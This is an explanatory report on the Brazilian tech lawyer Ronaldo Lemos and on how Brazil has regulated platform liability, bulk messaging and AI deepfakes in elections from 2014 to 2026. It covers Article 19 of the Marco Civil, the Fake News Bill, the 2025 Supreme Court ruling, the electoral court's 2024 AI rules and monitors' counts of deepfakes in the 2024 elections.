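# Ronaldo Lemos on AI, deepfakes and disinformation in Brazilian elections

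## Ronaldo Lemos, Brazil's internet law and election disinformation before 2023

Ronaldo Lemos is a Brazilian technology lawyer who helped write the country's main internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014. He founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research institute, and has been a columnist since 2009 for Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's most widely read newspapers. Over the same years, Brazilian campaigns moved online and false content spread there through automated Twitter accounts, bulk WhatsApp messages and, later, deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's face or voice. Lemos has written about these problems as a commentator, and he also helped write the rule that determined when a social network was legally responsible for what its users posted.

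Lemos earns part of his living in the field he comments on. He is a partner at the law firm Rennó Penteado Sampaio Advogados, where he leads the technology practice, and he sits on Spotify's Safety Advisory Council, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ronaldo Lemos* profile. His role most relevant to this subject is his seat on the Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content on Meta's platforms. Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced him as one of the first 20 members on 6 May 2020. Members could overturn the company's decisions on individual posts and recommend policy changes, Culliford (2020) reported for Reuters in *Factbox*. The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* page still listed him in April 2026.

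Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million. In *Facebook's Oversight Board*, his Folha column that month, Lemos (2020) argued that the Board was independent because its members serve fixed terms, cannot be removed at the company's wish and have no duty to raise its profits. These rules protect individual members, but the Board still depends on Meta's willingness to top up the trust. Meta has agreed to do so through 2028, the Board's co-chair announced (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*). Meta also owns WhatsApp, the app at the centre of the 2018 scandal described below.

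### The making of the Marco Civil

In May 2007 Lemos published an article arguing that the Brazilian internet needed a civil regulatory framework. He was then director of the Center for Technology and Society at the law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio, and that year he formed a partnership with the Ministry of Justice's Secretariat for Legislative Affairs to draft the framework. In an interview for the Oversight Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, he describes the project as resistance to "many efforts to control or even censor the internet" in the 2000s. He traces his dislike of censorship to his childhood under the military dictatorship, when censors cut scenes from the films he went to see.

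The partners drafted the law through public consultation. The first online consultation ran from 29 October to 17 December 2009 and drew more than 800 substantive contributions. The second ran from 8 April to 30 May 2010 and took comments on a draft text. Lemos wrote the first version of the bill from this material, though many civil society groups and academics had contributed to it.

The government sent the bill to Congress in August 2011, where it stalled. Telecommunications companies, broadcasters, copyright holders and law enforcement officials opposed parts of it, according to the legal scholar Artur Pericles Lima Monteiro (*The Last Breaths of Brazil’s Marco Civil?*). The bill moved forward because Edward Snowden disclosed that US agencies had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, who signed it in April 2014.

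### How Article 19 worked

Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. This rule applied during both elections discussed here. Brazil's constitutional court, the Supreme Federal Court (STF), narrowed the rule in 2025.

Suppose a Facebook user falsely claims, three weeks before a vote, that a candidate for mayor has just been jailed for bribery. The candidate can report the post to Facebook, which may delete it under its own rules or leave it up without becoming liable, however obvious the falsehood. To force its removal, the candidate must go to court, which during a campaign means an electoral judge, and identify the exact post. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice interpreted this to mean that the candidate must supply the post's web address. If the judge finds that the post breaks the law, the judge orders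 Facebook to remove it, within the technical limits of its service. Facebook becomes liable for the damage only if it fails to comply, so it owes nothing for harm done before it obeys the order.

The law had two exceptions. For intimate images published without consent, a notice from the victim was enough. Copyright claims stayed under copyright law, because rights holders' lobbying had blocked the whole bill. Monteiro notes that even after 2014 some electoral courts held platforms liable on notice alone, until electoral legislation and the rules under it adopted the Article 19 model.

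The early draft obliged platforms to act on a complaint. The drafters added the court-order requirement only at the second consultation, to prevent private censorship. Brazilian case law before 2014 had given companies a motive to delete whatever anyone complained about, because they could owe damages if they refused but risked nothing by deleting a lawful post. In an election, a complaint-based rule would give every campaign an easy way to silence its critics. Lemos made a related point in his 2020 column about a European ruling that obliged Google to remove "inadequate" or "irrelevant" search results on request. Google had received 2.4 million such requests by 2018 and was deciding internally what those words meant, without publishing its reasons. Lemos called this an enormous exercise of power.

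The main objection is that the injured person has to find the post, pay for a lawyer and wait for a court order, while a company that knows the post is false may lawfully keep showing it. If the post appears two days before an election, an order that arrives after the vote does little good. Copies add to the work because each has its own web address. Some Brazilian courts had earlier taken the opposite view, that platforms should bear the full risk of their users' illegal acts.

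### A court that writes campaign rules

The judge in the example belongs to a separate branch of the Brazilian judiciary that both runs elections and rules on election disputes. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) heads this branch. Its seven members are three justices of the STF, two from the Superior Court of Justice and two lawyers. The TSE registers presidential candidates, oversees the electronic voting system and announces the result.

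The TSE also writes election rules under powers granted by Congress. The Electoral Code of 1965 lets it issue the instructions needed to carry out the code. Under the Elections Law of 1997, the court should issue its instructions by 5 March of the election year, after a public hearing, and may not use them to restrict rights or create penalties beyond those in the statute. These instructions, called resolutions, bind parties, candidates and platforms. This power lets the TSE respond to new technology much faster than Congress can, and it is the legal basis for the court's 2024 AI rules. It also means that the same judges write the rules, apply them and punish breaches.

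### What Lemos wrote in 2018

On 8 April 2018, six months before a presidential election, Folha published *Com avanço tecnológico, fake news vão entrar em fase nova e preocupante* ("With technological progress, fake news will enter a new and worrying phase"), a long article that Lemos wrote with the computer scientist Virgílio Almeida and the data protection lawyer Danilo Doneda. Almeida, Doneda and Lemos (2018) opened by describing a software-generated video in which Michelle Obama appeared to undress for the camera. They wrote that such tools, once limited to Hollywood, were becoming available to everyone, and that voice cloning soon would be too. In their view, false text was only the beginning, and an era of "deep fake news" would follow.

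As political examples, they asked how anyone could establish that a scene of a politician taking a bribe was false, and warned that a forged clip of a policeman shooting an innocent man could set off a riot or a lynching before anybody had time to expose it. They added that forensic science was lagging behind video, citing Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting fakes. The lynching example is awkward for Article 19, whose procedure assumes there is time to go to a judge. They did not discuss that difficulty.

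They wrote that many bots, automated accounts that imitate people, can together make a post look popular. The platform's ranking algorithm, which treats popularity as a sign of interest, then shows the post to real users. They cited an estimate that Twitter had 29 to 49 million bots, or 9% to 15% of its active accounts. They wanted rules to make automated accounts transparent and open to audit, but not a ban, since bots also answer customers and monitor public spending.

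To explain why lies spread, though, they relied on a study by Deb Roy and colleagues at MIT of 126,000 chains of tweets, which found that false stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be passed on, chiefly because they were more novel. The Folha article left out the study's finding that bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate. Those figures suggest that people, rather than bots, do most of the damage, at least on English-language Twitter.

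Their passage on messaging apps has held up best. On Facebook or YouTube, an algorithm chooses what users see, so a government or the public can contest its settings. WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal have no such algorithm, and users pass content on to people they know. Almeida and colleagues asked how anyone could restrain false content there but offered no answer. Two years later, Congress tried to do so with the Fake News Bill.

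The three authors opposed laws that would have judges punish false news by ruling on what is true. They wrote that such laws directly attack freedom of expression and may not work. This is consistent with Article 19, under which a judge asks whether a post is unlawful, for instance because it defames someone. They preferred a European expert group's programme: more transparency about online news and the targeting of readers, media education, tools for journalists, support for a varied press, and continued research. These measures are slow and would not have helped a candidate that October. They also stressed data protection, and suggested that recent elections in France, Germany and Italy had suffered less disinformation because those countries restrict the collection of personal data, but they offered no measurements to support this. Brazil passed its own data protection law in August 2018,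 and it was in force for the 2022 election, which was still turbulent.

### Bulk messages in 2018

Six months later, on 18 October 2018, the reporter Patrícia Campos Mello revealed in Folha that companies had bought packages of mass WhatsApp messages attacking the Workers' Party. The runoff between Jair Bolsonaro and the party's candidate, Fernando Haddad, was ten days away. The scandal did not depend on synthetic video. Each contract was worth up to 12 million reais and covered hundreds of millions of messages, according to a summary by the news site Congresso em Foco. Campos Mello named the retail chain Havan, whose owner openly backed Bolsonaro and denied buying any such service. Bolsonaro denied taking part, the same site reported the next day in *Bolsonaro nega participação em fraude no WhatsApp e anuncia ação contra Haddad* (2018).

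The legal complaint was mostly about campaign finance. A company that pays for messages to help a candidate is making an undeclared campaign donation, which Brazilian law forbids, and a court that found the abuse serious enough could remove the winning ticket from office. Article 19 was of little use against these messages because a private, encrypted message has no public address for a judge to put in an order, and by the time a lawyer sees one, it may have passed through thousands of groups.

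In an October 2018 report, *Poder Computacional*, ITS Rio's researchers found signs of automation in WhatsApp groups that discussed the election. This supported what Lemos and his co-authors had written about bots and messaging apps, although such signs do not show who paid for the automation.

The TSE took three years to rule on the case against Bolsonaro and his running mate. In the TSE's *Ação de Investigação Judicial Eleitoral 0601968-80.2018.6.00.0000* (2021), the reporting judge, Luis Felipe Salomão, accepted that bulk messaging had taken place but did not find proof that it was serious enough to justify removing the winners. The court dismissed the claims. By then Bolsonaro had served most of his term. The Brazilian Report (2022), an English-language news outlet, wrote that the electoral courts had been unprepared in 2018 and had spent the campaign trying to catch up.

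### The 2022 election

Automated accounts had been part of Brazilian campaigns since at least the 2014 presidential race, which Arnaudo (2017) examined for the University of Oxford in *Computational Propaganda in Brazil*. In *Bots, Elections, and Controversies*, Pacheco (2023) analyzed 437 million tweets from 13 million accounts across the 2018 and 2022 election cycles and found an almost steady rise in bot activity, with a surge during the pandemic. These counts do not show how many voters changed their minds. By early 2022, the authorities' concern about messaging apps had shifted from WhatsApp to Telegram, which the 2018 article had also named.

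A political deepfake also circulated fairly widely during that campaign. It altered footage of Jornal Nacional, TV Globo's evening news programme, so that the presenter Renata Vasconcellos appeared to announce a poll with Bolsonaro ahead of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The real poll had Lula in front. Lemos and his co-authors had imagined deepfakes that put a politician in an invented scene, but this one relied on a newsreader's credibility to make a false poll result believable. Any viewer could check the result against the published poll, which made the clip much easier to refute than a fake bribe would be.

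Forensic tools for clips without such a check remained immature, and Farid's 2018 complaint still applied. A researcher quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), the magazine of São Paulo's state research foundation, described an algorithm that searches video for inconsistencies such as mismatched contrast. The team had not yet tested it on fakes made with a wider range of programs.

Ten days before the runoff of October 2022, long past the usual March date for new rules, the TSE cut the time platforms had to obey its removal orders from the usual 24 hours to two, with fines of up to 150,000 reais. Its president, Alexandre de Moraes, justified the change by citing a 47% rise in disinformation reports sent to platforms in the twelve days after the first round. That figure counts complaints, so it depends partly on how many people were looking for disinformation. The new resolution also let Moraes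 extend an earlier ruling to identical copies without a new request, so he could act when the same content reappeared at other addresses. He could also suspend a platform for up to 24 hours if it repeatedly disobeyed.

A judge still had to give the order, so the core of Article 19 survived. But the resolution also let the court shut down accounts that persistently published "false or decontextualized information". That comes close to having judges rule on truth, which Lemos and his co-authors had opposed in 2018. It is hard to establish whether the resolution worked, because the court sealed the records of these proceedings. At the end of 2023, Monteiro could find only a few that were open.

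## The Fake News Bill and the Supreme Court ruling on platform liability

Congress began work on its own response to bulk messaging in May 2020, when Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the Fake News Bill (PL 2630/2020). This was more than two years before the TSE issued its emergency rules of October 2022. The Senate passed one version of the bill, and the Chamber of Deputies drafted two more but never voted on either. In 2025 the STF changed the rule on platform liability.

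In *Combater a disseminação de fake news e promover educação sobre mídia*, Eugênio (2020) interviewed Lemos for the Tide Setubal Foundation, a Brazilian charity, on 21 February, three months before the bill existed. Lemos was less worried about the large platforms than about the hidden suppliers behind disinformation campaigns, which he described as small firms that track users, run bots and fake personas, and build propaganda sites for anyone who can pay. He said that internet protocols identify machines, not people, so paid propaganda can pass for an ordinary citizen's opinion.

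Lemos said he would protect freedom of expression even for people who spread falsehoods, but that nobody has a "right to virality". A law based on this distinction could restrict bought or automated reach without requiring a judge to decide whether a post is true. He did not propose a legal mechanism for doing so.

### The Senate text of 2020

The Senate passed the bill on 30 June 2020 by 44 votes to 32, according to Notife's *El Senado brasileño aprobó una polémica ley contra las "fake news"* (2020). The law firm BMA explained in *Brazil's Senate approves Bill on fake news* (2020) that the bill covered social networks and messaging services with more than two million users.

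Earlier drafts of the bill would have required social networks to demand identity documents from their users. Jornal do Tocantins reported that senators softened this requirement after criticism from civil society groups. Under the text they passed, a platform could ask for a document if someone had reported the account, if the account looked fake or like an undeclared bot, or if a court ordered the check.

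The most disputed clause, on traceability, required messaging apps to keep records of who forwarded a mass-shared message. Suppose a false notice that polling stations have moved circulates on WhatsApp. If more than five people sent it to groups or broadcast lists within 15 days, WhatsApp would have to keep a record for three months of who forwarded it, when, and how many people received it. If the notice reached fewer than 1,000 people, WhatsApp would destroy the record. Otherwise, a judge could open it to find those responsible for spreading unlawful content.

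The clause addressed a gap in evidence. In 2021 the TSE dismissed the 2018 bulk-messaging case for lack of proof that the messaging was serious enough to justify removing the winners. A forwarding record would at least have shown how widely a message spread.

But WhatsApp cannot know, when someone first forwards a message, whether it will later cross the threshold. It would have to log every forward, including private ones, and delete most of the data afterwards. The log would also be easy to evade, since taking a screenshot or retyping the text starts a new chain. Organised senders would learn to do this, but an aunt who forwarded the notice to her family group would still be on the list. Facebook, Google, Twitter and WhatsApp said in a joint statement that the bill conflicted with the right to privacy and left room for abuse.

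The companies had an obvious interest in the outcome, but independent groups objected too. A week before the Senate vote, Human Rights Watch (2020) criticised the draft for vague provisions that would penalise lawful speech and association, in some cases with prison. The federal council of Brazil's bar association, the OAB, considered an opinion on the text the Senate had passed. The opinion opens with Nietzsche's line that there are no facts, only interpretations. Lemos and his co-authors had made this point more practically in 2018, when they opposed laws that would have judges rule on what is true.

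Identification and traceability are both attempts to restore the authorship that Lemos thought the internet had lost, but that does not mean he supports either. His February interview was about well-funded groups, and he did not suggest identifying ordinary users.

### The working group's text of 2021

The Chamber gave the bill to a working group, where Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil drafted the text as rapporteur. The group finished in December 2021. It dropped user identification and replaced the general forwarding record with court orders aimed at particular users. This removed the main privacy objection, but a judge would now need a suspect before asking for data.

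The group's version of the bill also made it a crime to promote or finance the mass spread, through bots and similar means, of messages known to be false that could undermine an election. This came closer to targeting the paid industry that Lemos had described, though a court would still have to find that a message was false. The group added two other provisions that later caused trouble. One required platforms to pay news publishers for journalism, and the other extended to social media the immunity that the constitution gives members of Congress for their opinions. In April 2022 the bill's supporters tried to send it straight to the floor but won only 249 of the 257 votes they needed.

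### The bar statement that Lemos signed in 2023

On 8 January 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the STF. Flávio Dino, the justice minister, responded with a package that included a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately and lapses unless Congress approves it. According to press reports, the measure would have required platforms to remove attacks on the democratic order without waiting for a court.

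The São Paulo branch of the bar association (OAB SP) objected shortly after 27 January in *Regulação de plataformas na internet*, signed by its president, Patrícia Vanzolini, and by Lemos, who chaired its technology and innovation committee. They argued that emergency laws have a bad record and that changes to internet law need broad consultation, as the Marco Civil had. They also defended Article 19 as a "fragile balance" between users' freedom of expression and innovation. They wrote that an exception for antidemocratic content would leave private companies to decide what counts as an attack on the rule of law, and they thought judges should weigh fundamental rights against each other. They cited criticism of Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law that gave large networks 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts.

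Platforms already make such decisions every day under their own rules, but liability would revive the incentive they had before 2014 to delete content whenever they were in doubt.

As an alternative, Vanzolini and Lemos recommended that the state "follow the money" by identifying who finances antidemocratic campaigns and dismantling the operation. This would spare ordinary users from surveillance, but it is slow, judging by the three years the TSE spent on the 2018 case. Consultation is also slow. The Marco Civil took seven years from Lemos's first article to the president's signature.

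In both the 2020 interview and the 2023 bar statement, Lemos's main point was to direct attention to the people who pay for disinformation. The statement added an explicit defence of Article 19, which the interview had not discussed. Neither contains a verdict on the Fake News Bill, since the interview came before it and the statement mentioned it only as an example of a long debate without consensus. The statement was a joint text, so it is weaker evidence of Lemos's own priorities than a column would be. He signed it under his bar title, with no mention of his seat on Meta's Oversight Board, although Article 19 protected Meta from liability.

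### The text of April 2023

The government dropped the decree and put its ideas into the bill. It sent the Chamber a proposal with 59 articles, and Silva's new version had 66, according to a technical note by researchers at IDP (2023), a law school in Brasília. The central idea was a duty of care, which would oblige platforms to act against certain serious content without waiting for a court order. The principle is older than the platforms, as desinformante (2023), a Brazilian site that covers disinformation, pointed out. Luís Roberto Barroso, a justice of the STF, had endorsed it at a UNESCO conference in Paris that February.

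Platforms would have had to assess the risks created by their systems, including recommendation algorithms, and act to reduce the spread of listed crimes such as attacks on the democratic order, terrorism, racism and offences against children. A single missed post would not normally have made a company liable. If the risk became acute, the authorities could have opened a "security protocol" of up to 30 days, during which platforms that neglected their duty of care could have owed damages for users' posts. Platforms would have shared liability at any time for posts they were paid to promote. Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the TSE, had argued for this in March, saying that a company that earns money from a piece of information must take responsibility for it, according to Itabira Online.

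The text also required regular transparency reports and kept the payment for journalism and the immunity for politicians. The immunity was at odds with the rest of the bill, because platforms would have hesitated to remove posts by members of Congress, who have some of the largest political audiences in the country.

The legal scholars Diogo Coutinho and Beatriz Kira made perhaps the best case for the bill. They argued in *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* (2023) that its nickname was misleading, because the text went well beyond punishing people who promote or finance disinformation and regulated companies with significant power, as other countries were starting to do. In *O caso Telegram* (2023), they stressed that platforms would have to account for how they recommend and moderate content. A court order under Article 19 deals with one post at a time and does not show how an algorithm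 spread it. Their case overlaps with Lemos's earlier work at least on transparency, since he and his co-authors had asked in 2018 for automated accounts that outsiders could audit.

The free-expression objection to the duty of care is that a company under threat of fines will delete borderline speech. Supporters could answer that the duty covers a platform's overall conduct, not individual posts. But if an official judges that conduct by counting the bad posts that stayed up, the company still has a reason to delete whatever looks risky. Silva had removed the planned regulator from the bill to win votes, so nobody could say who would judge a platform's conduct or how.

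### How the bill stalled

On 25 April 2023 the Chamber approved urgency, which allows a bill to skip the committees, by 238 votes to 192. It scheduled the vote on the text for 2 May.

On 1 May Google put a link on its Brazilian search page to an article warning that the bill could increase confusion about what is true and false. The national consumer authority opened a case and ordered Google to also publicise arguments in favour of the bill, Cleber Toledo reported. The authority's head, Wadih Damous, saw signs that the company had run covert political advertising. Google removed the link. The complaint was that Google had argued against the bill on the page where most Brazilians look for information, without labelling its message as advertising.

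Silva did not have the votes to pass the bill, so on 2 May he asked Arthur Lira, the Chamber's president, to take it off the agenda, and Lira agreed. A week later Telegram sent all its users in Brazil a message attacking the bill. Moraes ordered the company to delete the message and send a correction or face suspension, and Telegram complied. Silva told Brasil de Fato that the companies wanted to bring Congress to its knees and might do the same to a president. Moraes's order was also a problem, because a judge had suppressed an opinion about pending legislation.

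The journalists Laura Scofield and Natalia Viana attribute the bill's defeat to the technology companies in the title of their article, *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"*. They also describe a growing closeness between the companies and the far right. In April 2025 Bolsonaro, by then on trial for an attempted coup, visited Facebook's office in Brasília. That visit shows access two years after the bill was withdrawn, but it cannot explain how deputies counted votes in 2023. Telegram's message came too late to affect the withdrawal.

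The companies also had many allies. Evangelical deputies feared that the bill would restrict religious speech. On Twitter, Bolsonaro's supporters and defenders of the Lava Jato anti-corruption investigation together produced about 73.4% of interactions about the bill, mostly about censorship, according to FGV ECMI's *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill*. The Google episode mobilised the bill's supporters, but the right remained much more active. These figures measure activity on Twitter, which a deputy reading the replies to a post might easily have mistaken for public opinion.

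Later in 2023 Silva agreed to move the economic parts, including payment for journalism, into another bill that the Chamber would vote on first. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, accused Moraes of illegally blocking accounts. Three days later Lira and the party leaders removed Silva as rapporteur, according to Bernardes (2024). Lira promised a new working group, and the 2023 text did not advance.

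### What the Supreme Court decided

Meanwhile, the STF had been considering two older appeals. In one, a teacher had sued Google over a community that users had created to insult her on Orkut, Google's former social network. The lower courts ordered Google to remove the community and pay compensation. Google appealed, arguing that it owed nothing because it had obeyed the removal order, according to the case summary in the STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025). The other appeal concerned a fake Facebook profile.

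At a public hearing in March 2023, one speaker defended Article 19, saying it was meant to contain an "epidemic" of lawsuits, speed up cases and make plaintiffs specify what they wanted removed, according to the transcript in ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023). Fewer lawsuits help courts and companies, but counting them does not show how many injured people gave up.

On 26 June 2025, after six consecutive sessions, the court ruled by 8 votes to 3 that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, Agência Brasil (2025) reported. The majority thought a rule based on court orders no longer gave enough protection against disinformation and crime online, according to a summary published by Chambers, a legal directory. The justices reached this result for different reasons, and Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, noted in *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform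 Liability* (2025) that their views were not fully aligned.

On 17 June 2026, the court finished hearing requests to clarify the ruling. The rules below follow the consolidated wording Justice Dias Toffoli proposed at that stage, in *Proposta consolidada*.

| Content | When the platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other attacks on a person's honour | After it disobeys a court order |
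| Private messages, email and closed video calls | After it disobeys a court order |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts; accounts reported as fake | After a notice, unless it examined the case carefully and can show reasonable doubt that the content is illegal |
| Paid or boosted posts; content spread by artificial means | Without any notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
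| A closed list of grave crimes | When it fails systematically to prevent or remove them |

The last row is the duty of care, which covers attacks on democratic institutions, terrorism, incitement to suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women, serious crimes against children and human trafficking. The list does not include lies about a candidate. A platform does not breach this duty by missing a single illegal post, though it can still become liable for that post after a notice.

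The false post in the earlier example claims that a candidate for mayor has been jailed for bribery. If no campaign is under way, the platform is still not liable until it disobeys a court order, because the post attacks the politician's honour, though it may remove the post after a complaint. Once a judge has found the post unlawful, every social network must remove identical copies as soon as someone notifies it, without a new order. This addresses the old complaint that victims had to pursue each web address separately. If the author paid to boost the post, the court presumes that the platform was at fault from the start.

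Little changes for private WhatsApp messages like those of 2018. But the exemption covers only communication between individuals, so a public Telegram channel with a large audience may well fall outside it.

Much of this resembles the April 2023 bill. The court adopted a duty of care, stricter liability for paid content and annual transparency reports, but left out the bill's provisions on payment for journalism and immunity for politicians. It also asked Congress to legislate. With no statute in place, the judges designed a detailed regulatory system while deciding two appeals, one about a fake profile and the other about an insulting web page.

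The ruling also requires companies to decide for themselves whether many posts are criminal, which Vanzolini and Lemos had warned against in 2023. The court limited this problem by keeping the court-order rule for attacks on honour, where politicians have the most reason to complain about critics, and the 2026 revision limited it further by adding the defence of reasonable doubt. But if a platform wrongly deletes a post under the duty of care, the author can ask a judge to restore it but is owed no compensation, so platforms still risk less by wrongly deleting a post than by wrongly leaving it up. This comparison is based on the bar statement, which predates the ruling by more than two years, and is not Lemos's own assessment of the ruling.

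The most important clause for elections leaves electoral legislation and the TSE's own regulations in force alongside the new rules. If the false post about the mayoral candidate appears during a campaign, the TSE's rules therefore come first. By June 2025 the TSE's rules already included platform duties from its 2024 resolution. Paula Coutinho (2026) reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, for the trade site TeleSíntese, that the STF also gave companies 60 days to put the duty of care into practice. The period runs from the publication of the minutes of the June 2026 judgment, so it could not end before 16 August, the day the official campaign for the 2026 general election began.

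## The electoral court's AI rules and the 2024 municipal elections

Lemos's clearest account before the 2024 elections of what he expected from deepfakes was the 2018 article he wrote with Virgílio Almeida and Danilo Doneda. No column, interview or testimony could be located from 2023 or 2024 in which he discusses AI in campaigns, so his opinion of the AI rules that the TSE adopted in February 2024 is unknown. The 2018 article's predictions are specific enough to check against the 2024 campaign.

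The website of Lemos's institute, ITS Rio, lists two articles on deepfakes, *Videos Can No Longer Be Trusted* and *What Should You Do If Someone Creates a Deepfake of You?*, without naming an author. An undated slide deck by one of the institute's project directors, *Aplicação e implicações da IA nas eleições e na disseminação de informações*, quotes the advice that people should stop believing online images and videos "as a matter of course". The advice is sensible, but it also helps politicians disown genuine recordings, as at least one candidate may have done in 2024.

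### What the resolution required

With the Fake News Bill stalled in Congress, the TSE acted alone and approved Resolution 23,732 on 27 February 2024. The resolution added articles to the court's 2019 rules on campaign advertising, which is why the new articles have numbers like 9-B. In at least three cases before the resolution passed, WhatsApp groups had already shared fake audio clips in which likely candidates for mayor seemed to insult public servants or opponents, according to DFRLab's *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024). DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, followed the elections with NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

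Article 9-B requires a campaign that uses AI to create, replace, merge or overlay images or sounds to say so prominently and name the technology. In audio, the notice must come at the start. A still image needs a visible label and a notice in its audio description. Video must follow the rules for both audio and still images, and printed material needs a notice on every page or side with AI content. Campaigns don't need a label for improving picture or sound quality, for logos and similar graphics, or for the old practice of pasting a candidate and a supporter into one photograph. Slides by TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, list these requirements by medium.

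The same article allows chatbots and avatars within limits. A labelled chatbot may answer questions about a candidate's transport plan, but it may not pose as the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks these rules, the platform or a judge must remove the content or cut off the service.

Article 9-C contains two bans. The first forbids fabricated or manipulated content, made by any means, that spreads "notoriously untrue or out-of-context facts" and could damage the balance of the election or the integrity of the electoral process. The second forbids using deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice, to help or harm a candidacy. It covers living, dead and fictitious people, and applies even if the person gave permission or the deepfake is neither misleading nor harmful.

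Under the resolution, a breach of either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the candidate can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. It matters that these offences already existed, because the TSE may not create new penalties by resolution. JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning* (2024) reports that Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, publicly warned candidates that they could lose their candidacy or mandate for using AI to attack opponents.

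Article 9-D requires platforms that carry political content to act against serious falsehoods about the electoral process. They must adopt suitable terms of use, offer reporting channels, improve their recommendation systems and, in election years, assess their own effect on the integrity of the vote. Platforms that sell political advertising must also keep a searchable public archive showing who paid for each ad, how much they spent and whom it reached. In May 2024 Google stopped accepting election ads in Brazil, saying the archive was technically difficult and the definition of political content too broad. The transparency rules also led X to stop selling political ads at about the same time.

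Article 9-E, the most far-reaching of the rules, made platforms jointly liable if they failed to remove certain content immediately during the election period, even without a complaint or court order. This content included antidemocratic acts, hate speech, serious falsehoods about the voting process, and AI content without the required label. Article 19 of the Marco Civil, including its court-order requirement, was still fully in force. Google and Meta asked the TSE to change the text, but the court refused.

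In early 2023, Lemos signed a bar association statement opposing this kind of liability for antidemocratic posts, but the statement came a year before the resolution and so does not address Article 9-E itself. DFRLab noted that the resolution did not define a "decontextualized fact" or include a way to measure a platform's compliance, which gave companies another reason to delete too much.

### Three cases under the rules

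If a candidate for councillor uses an AI program to write and sing a campaign jingle, the recording satisfies Article 9-B if it opens with a notice that says AI produced it and names the program. Article 9-C forbids the jingle if the program imitates a famous singer, even if the singer agrees. An invented singer is a harder case. Read literally, Article 9-C could forbid this too, because a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody is the voice of a fictitious person and the jingle is meant to help a candidate.

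This result is awkward because jingles were one of the main uses of AI in the campaign. Data Privacy Brasil's *Generative AI and the first round of the 2024 elections* (2024) found that AI was widely used to make them and to help low-budget campaigns produce other content. The electoral lawyers Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar content inconsistently. Making a deepfake used to mean altering an existing video, but generative AI can produce the same result from scratch. It has therefore become hard to distinguish synthetic content that needs a label from deepfakes, which are banned even when labelled.

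The deepfake ban is easier to apply when the candidate shown consents. Bruno Reis, a candidate for mayor of Salvador, posted two AI-made videos of himself dancing to his campaign jingles. Even if perfectly labelled, such a video breaks Article 9-C because it uses a synthetic image of a living person to favour a candidacy. Under this strict rule, judges don't have to work out whether viewers were fooled, which there is no time to do during a campaign, but the rule also forbids jokes that fool no one.

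The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) took the strict view in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), a case from Fortaleza about a social media post with an altered image and voice. The judges treated the ban as objective, meaning that using the forbidden technique is enough to break it. They unanimously upheld the penalty, a fine rather than disqualification, against Evandro Leitão, who had won the mayoral election. The decision came on 8 May 2026, 19 months after the vote, and corrected the regional court's legal reading of the facts.

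Forged documents fall under different rules from deepfakes. Two days before the first round in São Paulo, the mayoral candidate Pablo Marçal published a false medical record claiming that his rival Guilherme Boulos had used drugs. Alves and Marques use the episode in *Defesa cognitiva e soberania informacional* to examine how recommendation algorithms amplify disinformation. Such a document can be forged without AI, in which case Article 9-B requires no label. The deepfake ban does not apply either, because a document is not audio or video. That leaves the general ban on fabricated content, which as written is harder to enforce than the deepfake ban because a judge must find that the claim was notoriously untrue and could have damaged the balance of the election.

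The record was arguably the most serious fake of the first round, although its effect on the vote is unknown. Boulos still reached the runoff, and Marçal finished a close third.

### What the monitors found

The most detailed count is DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024). From 1 May to 27 October, its researchers searched websites, X, Facebook and Instagram for Portuguese mentions of deepfakes and artificial intelligence. They also followed 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics and 815 official accounts of actual and prospective mayoral candidates in state capitals. No reliable method exists for finding deepfakes across several platforms, so the researchers searched for people talking about them and would have missed any fake convincing enough to go unquestioned.

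Researchers found 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes in 67 cities, about 1% of the 5,568 municipalities that voted. São Paulo had the most, with eight. The 78 cases included 48 videos, 17 audio clips and six images. The researchers could not establish the original format of the rest.

| Content of the alleged deepfake | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accusations of crime or misconduct | 27 |
| Imitations of journalists or news reports | 10 |
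| False information about ballots, rallies and other political events | 8 |
| Satire and humour | 8 |
| Sexual images of female candidates | 5 |
| Misuse of Lula's or Bolsonaro's image | 4 |
| Financial scam | 1 |
| Original material unavailable for analysis | 15 |

The largest group resembles what Lemos and his co-authors imagined in 2018, when they asked how anyone could disprove a forged scene of a politician taking a bribe. In Ribeirão Pires, near São Paulo, a candidate for mayor reported a clip in which a synthetic copy of his voice seemed to admit tampering with an opinion poll. Lemos and his co-authors also feared that a forged video might set off a riot or a lynching, but DFRLab describes no such case.

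The imitations of journalists resembled the 2022 deepfake of a TV Globo presenter. Two candidates posted videos in which William Bonner, the anchor of Jornal Nacional, seemed to promote them. In one, the fake Bonner called Eliza Virginia, who was running for councillor in João Pessoa, the best candidate of 2024.

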